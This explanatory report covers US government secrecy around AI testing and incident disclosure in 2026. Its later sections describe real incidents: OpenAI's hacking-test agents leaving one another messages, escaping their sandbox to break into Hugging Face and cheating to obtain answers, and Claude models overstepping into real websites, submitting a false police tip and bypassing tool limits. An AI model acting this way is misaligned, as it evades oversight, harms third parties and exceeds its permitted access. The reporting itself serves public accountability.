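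The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for the records by the end of the month. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that later disclosure would be of little use because companies were releasing new models every few weeks, Congress was about to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, and California's legislature was writing AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

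The first records, 132 pages with nearly all the text blacked out, arrived within two weeks. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy, found little in them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the group's lead counsel, who told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

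Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. It lists 60 pages:

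- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July. The government cited the exemptions for classified records, for information that another statute protects, and for privileged advice and internal deliberation.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority. It cited privilege.
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government cited the exemptions for classified records, for information that another statute protects, and for confidential business information.

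The claim that the framework is classified is surprising after the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, but if the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone who saw it at the meeting should have had a security clearance. Someone may instead have classified it later, which the 2009 order on classification allows even after a request has arrived. Officials would then have been protecting a text that employees of several competing companies had already seen.

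Some of the other grounds for withholding this document also look weak. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which concerns information that companies share. The law seems unlikely to cover rules that officials wrote themselves, unless those rules repeat what companies told them. Courts also generally refuse to treat a policy that an agency has adopted as deliberation, although the privilege for presidential communications can protect finished documents. The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names, because it said they came from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. It may still win on the framework, since judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security.

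The index revealed a little about how the review works. Companies evidently sent officials lists of their customers, and officials wrote back to say which customers could have a model early. The first of these messages dates from 25 June, so the government was deciding who could use new models early more than five weeks before it completed the framework for those decisions.

No court had ruled on the government's grounds by early November, and no ruling or release of the framework appears to have followed by early December.

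### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and used to publish some of its results. On 30 September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Businesses considering the model could learn about these risks from the evaluation, while attackers could learn very little because the trick was already well known.

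In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A short pause made some sense, because the government was setting up a classified test and someone had to decide which of the centre's results might reveal its contents. That explanation becomes less convincing the longer the pause lasts.

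Members of both parties objected to the halt in publication. The *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research again, his office announced on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary to complain that the centre's latest work no longer covered propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). His complaint suggests that the centre was still publishing something, so the halt may not have been complete at first.

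By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently arranged for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and the money it needs, as its budget is $10 million a year.

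The account comes from two anonymous sources, neither of whom is quoted as saying that anyone changed a finding. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions. But the reporting arrangement and the halt in publication make each other worse. If the centre still published its results, outside researchers could rerun some of the tests and notice if a conclusion seemed too lenient. Because it does not, they cannot tell whether the critics' fear is justified.

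The centre was also in a weak position to resist. Khanna (2026) noted in his letter that its director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job four days after starting in April. His replacement stayed only a few months. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

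The centre never had a firm duty to publish. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. The centre's practice of publishing depended on officials' goodwill, so the administration could end it without changing a law or classifying any reports.

### What publication would give away

The administration has said little about why the framework should stay private. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether officials were worried about national security, wanted to avoid comments from outside experts, or had some other motive. Yet officials had told companies that they planned a public event in August to promote the framework.

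There is nevertheless a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. If its tasks leaked, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the review. A hostile government could use the tasks to improve its hacking tools, and might learn from them which kinds of attack the NSA finds difficult. The NSA would also have to write new tasks.

This argument applies to the test, but most of what outsiders have asked for is something else:

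| Item | Position in December 2026 | What disclosure would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Classified | A method that developers could evade and rivals could copy |
| Threshold for coverage | Reportedly classified | Part of a method, since a developer could aim just below it |
| Text of the framework | Withheld, with a claim in October that it is classified | Mostly procedure, though its security rules might help a thief |
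| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Unpublished | Criteria only |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld as classified and commercially confidential | No method, but a list of tempting targets |
| Legal authority | Withheld as privileged | Nothing technical |
| The centre's test results | Largely or wholly unpublished since June | Outcomes, unless a result describes a particular flaw |
| Number of models reviewed and covered | Unpublished | A count only |

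Hiding the threshold from the public does not stop developers from keeping a model just below it, because the order already lets officials share their assessments with developers. Secrecy might still prevent a foreign government from learning what level of ability worries the NSA.

There is also reason to give the partners' names some protection, since early access to an exceptionally good hacking model is enough to make a bank or power company worth attacking. But officials could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming them. Outsiders could then ask whether small hospitals and rural utilities were getting the same early warning as large banks.

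The security rules are the best reason for withholding part of the framework itself. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would attract thieves, and a description of how officials guard those details could help a thief. That justifies removing a page or two, but the government told Protect Democracy that it could not release any part of the seven pages.

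Critics with quite different politics have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules on AI, wrote in a post that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, expected the "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Justin Hendrix, editor of the non-profit publication Tech Policy Press, gave a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's request for an injunction (Hendrix, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

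These objections make a strong case against hiding the criteria and outcomes, but none of them requires the government to publish the benchmark. The secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms that hadn't been briefed might stay out of the review because they didn't know enough about it. Losing developers this way would weaken a voluntary scheme, especially if they were new and had little experience of handling dangerous models.

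Protect Democracy also argued that safety researchers could not tell whether the government tested for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint is fair, but answering it fully would mean describing part of the classified test. Officials could instead list the broad dangers they look for, such as a model escaping from a test environment, without publishing any tasks.

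Strangest of all, the administration stopped the centre's public reports in general, with no public exception for Chinese models, even though its new review framework does not cover open models or laboratories in rival countries. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The government can test these models without a company's permission and has no company secrets to protect. The DeepSeek report showed how useful the results could be to American businesses.

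### Allied governments and the British results

Outsiders cannot be certain whether the framework limits what a company may share with an allied government. The order does not mention allies. Its phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the American government sees a covered model first, and Protect Democracy reads the 30 days as a period of exclusive access. But the order does not use the word "exclusive", and a company might argue that sharing a model with a foreign testing institute for safety checks is not a release.

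It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Conner listed whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments among the questions still open in mid-October.

Allies have reason to care about the answer, because in June the US government cut off two leading models in an afternoon, and governments and companies outside the United States still can't read the rules that would govern the next such decision. Analysts abroad, including Reddy in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, soon wrote about the order's effect on other countries' access. In August, a group of American senators told the administration that a clear public framework would "give industry and allies confidence"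 in American AI, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

Britain has published the kind of result that the American centre now withholds. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The two OpenAI models took over the range, a simulated network for practising attacks, without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

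The institute also explained that the test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake had given the models more access at the start than intended. Readers could therefore allow for these conditions when judging the result. They could also compare it with OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk, which the institute said its findings supported.

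An attacker could learn from this that the models are worth stealing or misusing, but OpenAI's rating had already revealed that. Nobody could work out how to break into a network from a success rate and a price. Britain was selective about what it disclosed, since its cyber agency withheld the details of the cryptographic weaknesses that same week.

The British institute has roughly eight times the American centre's budget, which explains some of the difference in what each can test. But the American centre published the DeepSeek evaluation on its small budget, so money doesn't explain the difference in what they publish. An American hospital that wants a government assessment of how well an American model can attack its network now has to look for one in Britain.

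The British results also show that OpenAI let a foreign government examine its models closely, since turning off the safeguards would normally require the developer's help. The tests could have taken place after release, so they don't show that the American framework allows such access beforehand. If American officials do insist on testing first, Britain would receive a covered model only after the NSA had finished with it, and might find a problem too late to affect the American release.

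## AI under defence contracts and on classified networks

Defence and intelligence agencies now run frontier models on networks that require a security clearance. If a model's failure on one of these networks hurts someone, the public may find out only if the company discloses it, an official leaks it or a court orders the government to hand over its records. American courts are reluctant to order this when the government invokes national security, largely because of United States v. Reynolds, a case about a bomber that crashed in 1948.

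### The accident report in United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 caught fire and broke up over Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Six airmen and three civilian engineers died. Two of the engineers worked for the electronics company RCA, which was helping the Air Force develop a guidance system for pilotless aircraft, and the third worked for an RCA subcontractor. The three engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

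The Air Force first refused, saying its own regulations kept such reports private. When the judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force added that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The Air Force's top lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. The judge then ordered the government to show the report to him alone. The government refused, so he treated the negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000.

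In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three and formally recognised the state secrets privilege. The majority held that a judge must decide whether the circumstances justify the government's claim, but without forcing it to reveal the secret. If there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading it, even in private. The more the plaintiffs need the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim, but a valid claim prevails however great their need.

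The Court upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report. It reasoned that a report on a flight to test secret equipment might well mention the equipment, and that the widows could instead question the three surviving crew members, whom the Air Force had offered to make available. The widows settled for $170,000.

Judith Palya Loether, a daughter of one of the engineers, was seven weeks old when he died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. In 2000 she learned through the internet that the Air Force had declassified its accident reports, and she ordered the one on Waycross. Rudenstine (2013), in *The Irony of a Faustian Bargain*, describes what she received. An Air Force safety team had finished the report in January 1949 and marked it Secret. The team reached three conclusions:

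- The plane was not safe to fly, because nobody had carried out two orders to change its exhaust system and remove a fire hazard.
- The fire began when part of one engine's exhaust failed.
- The crew and passengers had not received a proper safety briefing.

The team also found that the pilot had shut down the wrong engine. It mentioned an "electronics project" but did not describe the equipment.

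The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, and it declined. They then sued for fraud on the court and lost. Writing for the appeals court in *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) required proof of deliberate and egregious deception. He found that the Air Force could honestly have meant that the workings of the B-29 itself were secret, and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read its claim that way in the 1950s. He added that apparently trivial details in the report might have interested a Soviet spy, such as the squadron's name and the mission's need for a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more.

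The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud court* describes the Air Force's sworn statements as false. The appeals court's ruling doesn't rule out an abuse of secrecy, because the judges decided only that the statements had a possible honest meaning, not that the whole report deserved to be secret. If the trial judge had read the report in private, he could have removed the squadron's name and the mission details and given the widows the finding about the exhaust.

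Rudenstine's better evidence of a cover-up is the government's written answers to the widows' questions. The government told them that the crew had extinguished the engine fire, although its investigators had found that the fire spread to the wing. The widows also asked whether the Air Force had ordered changes to reduce the risk of fire, when it had done so, and whether it had made them to this plane. The government answered only "no", although the Air Force had ordered such changes and had just not made them to this plane.

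Neither answer protected a military secret. In *Herring v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief opposing the families, government lawyers acknowledged that they knew of no sign that B-29 engine fires had been classified. Their better argument was that airmen will speak more freely to investigators if their statements stay private. That could justify withholding the witnesses' statements, but not the finding that the plane was unfit to fly.

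The contractor, RCA, couldn't find out why its engineers had died either, yet it had to decide whether to send more up in B-29s. Frank Folsom, a senior RCA executive, wrote to the Air Force in November 1948 to ask for the official report, and warned that RCA's work would slow down until he had a satisfactory reply. His letter prompted the inquiry that found the exhaust fault. The Air Force then refused him a copy and assured him that it never let unsafe aircraft fly except in extreme emergencies.

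### What AI companies have agreed to

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The agreements cover networks for secret data and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), the most highly classified systems. Anthropic was left out because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

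OpenAI published part of its defence contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, with some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help oversee the models. The agreement does not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement.

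None of the contract clauses that OpenAI has published requires anyone to report a malfunction. Unpublished clauses may do so, and the company's staff would probably notice many failures anyway because they work closely with the system. But they could not discuss classified details with colleagues who lack clearance, and those colleagues may maintain the version of the model that hospitals and banks use. A fault discovered on a military network could therefore remain in the civilian product.

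If a fault found on a classified network lies in the model itself, the company can try to reproduce it outside the network with ordinary data. The result would be the company's own finding, which classification rules would normally allow it to publish. This will not work for failures that depend on classified data or on tools that exist only inside the network. Staff who already know the classified information would also need the government's advice on what they could safely test.

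### Who hears about a malfunction

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which called for closer partnerships with AI companies, also deals with faults, though only in outline. It told officials to issue a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, including "reporting requirements", but did not specify who should report what to whom. It defined "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but did not use the term again. It also promised a classified annex, so some of the rules may be secret.

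The memorandum has clearer rules about control. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, because a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a soldier's equipment during an operation. The rule also creates a limited duty of notification, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault must tell the government before changing the military copy. But the company can't pause the system on its own, and the rule doesn't require the government to warn anyone else.

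Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agencies grant a waiver. On its face, publicising failures does not breach those policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its advice to contractors, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the policies to become contract requirements, so whether publicising failures could count as a breach will depend largely on their final wording.

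A week later the president signed a more detailed memorandum on cybersecurity, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It gave the director of the NSA 60 days to recommend standards for reporting incidents on national security systems, including thresholds for what agencies must report. An interagency committee then had 60 days to adopt the standards, and agencies had another 60 days to update their own rules, so the process could last until December.

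| Document | What it requires | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published clauses (February and March 2026) | No duty to report a malfunction | Nobody, though OpenAI staff may see it happen |
| NSPM-11 (5 June 2026) | A later policy with reporting requirements | Not specified |
| NSPM-12 (12 June 2026) | Reports of incidents above a threshold still to be set | The NSA's director or one of three chief information officers in the executive branch |

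An AI agent that deleted a classified database would probably count as an incident under the memorandum, but one that gave a commander bad advice might not, because the memorandum concerns the security of computer systems. The memorandum lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives to other agencies about a threat or weakness, so a warning could spread quickly inside the government. It does not require agencies to warn the public, other companies that use the same model, or allied governments. Some general laws on AI incidents don't require this either, because they exempt military systems.

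Members of Congress can question the department, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July 2026 letter from her office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, which raised the question of what it tells Congress and the public about how it uses these tools. The intelligence and armed services committees can also demand classified briefings, but they have to know that something has happened before they can ask about it.

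Suppose an AI system that plans supply flights on a classified network misreads a weight limit, causing a transport plane to crash. The public would learn of the crash, but not necessarily that an AI system had planned the flight. Soldiers' families generally can't sue the government over deaths in service, so the case would probably come from the family of a civilian contractor, as in the 1949 suit that led to *Reynolds*. The government could then claim that the system's logs were a state secret. Judges now often read disputed documents in private, but under *Reynolds* they can still accept the claim without doing so.

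### What Mythos found in classified systems

The public learned in June 2026 that American intelligence agencies had been testing their own secret networks with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a banking hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

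Twelve days later an official speaking anonymously gave the Associated Press a milder account. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. Anthropic had worked with the agencies through Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos to secure important software. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

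The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The official did not deny that Mythos later exploited the flaws, or that human testers did so with its help. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and may have shortened it. But "almost all" of the systems is a much larger claim than "certain vulnerabilities", and nobody has published how many systems the agencies tested.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, makes the important correction that this was an authorised exercise, not an outside attack. But Constantin goes too far in saying that nobody has claimed any real system was compromised, because Warner's remark, taken literally, is that claim.

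If Mythos only listed weaknesses, the test worked as intended and gave the agencies a list of repairs to make. If it got into almost every network it tried, a foreign intelligence service with a similar model might do the same, and may already have done so. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government that month that Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but not uniquely good. If they are right, other models may be able to find some of the same flaws, and the government will keep its advantage only while it repairs flaws faster than its rivals find them.

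The agencies had good reason to say little. Britain's AI Security Institute could publish how OpenAI's models performed against its practice network because that network was artificial. A success rate against real American systems would help an enemy decide whether to attack them, and details of the access the test started with or the flaws in those systems would help even more.

After Warner spoke, however, rivals and the public already had the most alarming version. If that version was wrong, a short correction on the record would have done little harm. Agencies usually avoid such corrections because, if they deny every false report, people will take silence about the next one as confirmation. That is sensible for an intelligence agency, but it leaves voters to choose between a senator's second-hand remark and an anonymous source. Even one agreed sentence on whether the model had entered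 any system and whether the agencies had since fixed the flaws would have helped voters judge the risk.

### An order without published evidence

The day after Warner's remark, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, probably because it could not check everyone's nationality in the ninety minutes it had. No published evidence connects the directive with the tests on classified systems.

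The public heard very little about why the government issued the directive. Finley identifies the reason only as a potential security issue, and reports that Anthropic did not think the issue justified the directive. The Congressional Research Service later described the episode as the suspension of a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which explains the general worry but not what had changed since Anthropic released Fable 5 widely earlier that month. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government asked it to lift the directive, arguing that taking away defenders' best tools "without a good reason" was dangerous.

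Export-control law makes this kind of order easy to issue. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the usual public-notice requirements and from ordinary court review, though a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Officials therefore had no general duty to publish their evidence or defend it before a judge, whereas in *Reynolds* the government had to persuade a court that a secret might exist.

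Acting quickly and saying nothing publicly can both be justified for a few days. If officials had learned of a way to turn Fable 5 into a weapon, describing it while millions of people could use the model would have been reckless. The case for silence became weaker once Anthropic had switched both models off, although the same method might have worked on other companies' models.

*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had allowed the models to return to their respective users. The lifting of the controls doesn't by itself show whether Anthropic had fixed a real danger or officials had decided they were mistaken. Other developers needed to know which it was, because if the danger was real, their own models might share it, and if it was not, they could lose a product in the same way. Foreign governments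 were in an even worse position, because the export-control order was aimed at their citizens and they could not check whether it responded to a dangerous finding or served American commercial interests.

### A secret government project

Some people want the government to run the most advanced AI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems far more capable than people within a few years, and thought the government would take charge of building them by about 2027 or 2028. The project might be a joint venture between the government, AI laboratories and cloud companies, with the core researchers moving to a secure site.

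Aschenbrenner's main reason was that he believed private laboratories could not stop Chinese spies from stealing their work, and that losing their lead this way would leave America racing a rival with no time to make the technology safe. He thought that with a secure lead, the project could slow down for some months at the most dangerous stage. He also trusted elected government, with its courts and military chain of command, to make life-and-death decisions better than a company's chief executive would.

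Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind such a race also show why it would be disastrous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. The race would also encourage both sides to neglect safety, and victory could give a few people in the winning government enough power to escape democratic control. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer restraint if it were confident that the other would also hold back.

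These arguments have opposite implications for whether accidents would become known. Aschenbrenner's project might well improve reporting inside the government. Officials would be on site, and inspectors and congressional committees could question the staff, whereas a private company may be able to hide a failure from everyone outside it. This is a serious advantage if the main danger is that nobody with authority learns of an accident in time to stop the work.

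Outsiders would lose almost every way of finding out about an incident. The government would own or control the project's information, which would remove the main legal obstacle to classifying it. Employees who talked could go to prison. The newest model might have no commercial version for foreign laboratories or independent researchers to test, in which case they could detect a failure only if it caused harm outside the site. The more the project's leaders feared sabotage, the more they would want to hide a failure, since it would reveal the project's progress and vulnerabilities.

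The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for disclosing accidents in secret programmes. In September 1944 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at a pilot plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard and killed two engineers. The Army hid what they had been working on. Secrecy was easier to defend in wartime than it would be in peacetime, and most of the people who needed the technical lesson were inside the project. After an AI accident, companies and foreign governments outside the project would probably be working on similar systems and could be about to make the same mistake.

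If Katzke and Futerman are right about the trust dilemma, secrecy over accidents would also remove some of the best evidence for restraint. A Chinese leader who learned that an American system had escaped its controls might conclude that a Chinese one could do the same. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that the leader might instead see a chance to catch up while the Americans fixed the system. This second reaction is more likely if the news comes from a spy and the American government denies it.

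## The AI incidents of 2026 that companies made public

OpenAI supplies models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and American intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in their own networks. Despite their strategic importance, both companies published a good deal about their own failures in 2026. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company, and in October Anthropic admitted that its models had misused real websites, including some run by government agencies. These admissions are the main evidence that companies and governments do not automatically hide failures in a technology they consider strategic.

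### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. In each exercise an agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left one another messages and got onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for solutions.

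The difficulty of the exercises was part of the cause, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the marking system would also check how they had found it.

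In its technical report, OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents had run their own code. The agents also took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. The government's unpublished review examines models before release, so it might never have covered this one.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, as its own chronology shows:

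| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system, and took it offline |
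| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI detected the problem eight days after the break-in began, notified the victim after nine days and told the public after ten. Going public within two days of detection is quick for any company. Counted from late May, however, the delay was much longer, at about eight weeks. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders already knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. Stopping the tests then might well have prevented the break-in. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

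None of this delay was due to national-security secrecy. The people who saw the first signs didn't tell others how significant they were, and the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board. A company can fail to disclose an incident because nobody in charge has understood it.

The incident would also have been difficult to conceal. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it told law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server and might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, although they apparently hadn't done so by 20 July. OpenAI found the connection only because its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging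 Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

### What OpenAI added later

The first announcement gave few details. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention the alerts of June and early July. It described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but explained a week later that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Three days after the announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

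OpenAI published the details on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement, in a 37-page technical report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published 91 pages on the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week included the attack on Hugging Face but not the missed warnings of May and June. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of those warnings, which reflect worst on its management, though the company did volunteer their dates.

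OpenAI handled the technical secrets sensibly. In July it told the software's maker about the flaw that had let the agents out. It left the product's name out of its first announcement that month and named it a week later. It published most of the method in August, which allowed some time for repairs without hiding that an attack had happened. The August report still refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1".

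### Anthropic searches its own records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. All three incidents happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet.

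Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company's earlier search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. Staff discovered it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and Anthropic published it on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before, and found nothing else as serious. The January case does not look like a cover-up, since Anthropic seems not to have known about it until August. But without METR's request, the company might not have looked at those transcripts.

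A government also disclosed an incident from its own testing. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report even though its own choices had contributed to the incident, since it had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Government involvement in a test evidently doesn't have to mean secrecy, even when intelligence agencies use the model.

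### The false murder tip and the visa applications

The October report was about less dramatic behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required payment or special access;
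- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than those it had disclosed in July and September.

The best-known case began when Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions banned several risky actions but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police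 system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

Anthropic did not name any of the agencies. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that the organisations had asked it not to. The victims therefore requested at least some of the secrecy.

Two of the names came out within a day or so. The Philadelphia Police Department identified itself in a public statement, and CBS News covered the story in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) while the police still described Anthropic's report as forthcoming. A State Department official told Axios about the other. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through the department's public website. The department processed none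 of them, and the official said the model had not hacked its systems.

The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. This gives the following delays, in which the ranges allow for the missing days of the month:

| Incident | When it happened | When the agency heard | From event to notification | From event to publication on 9 October |
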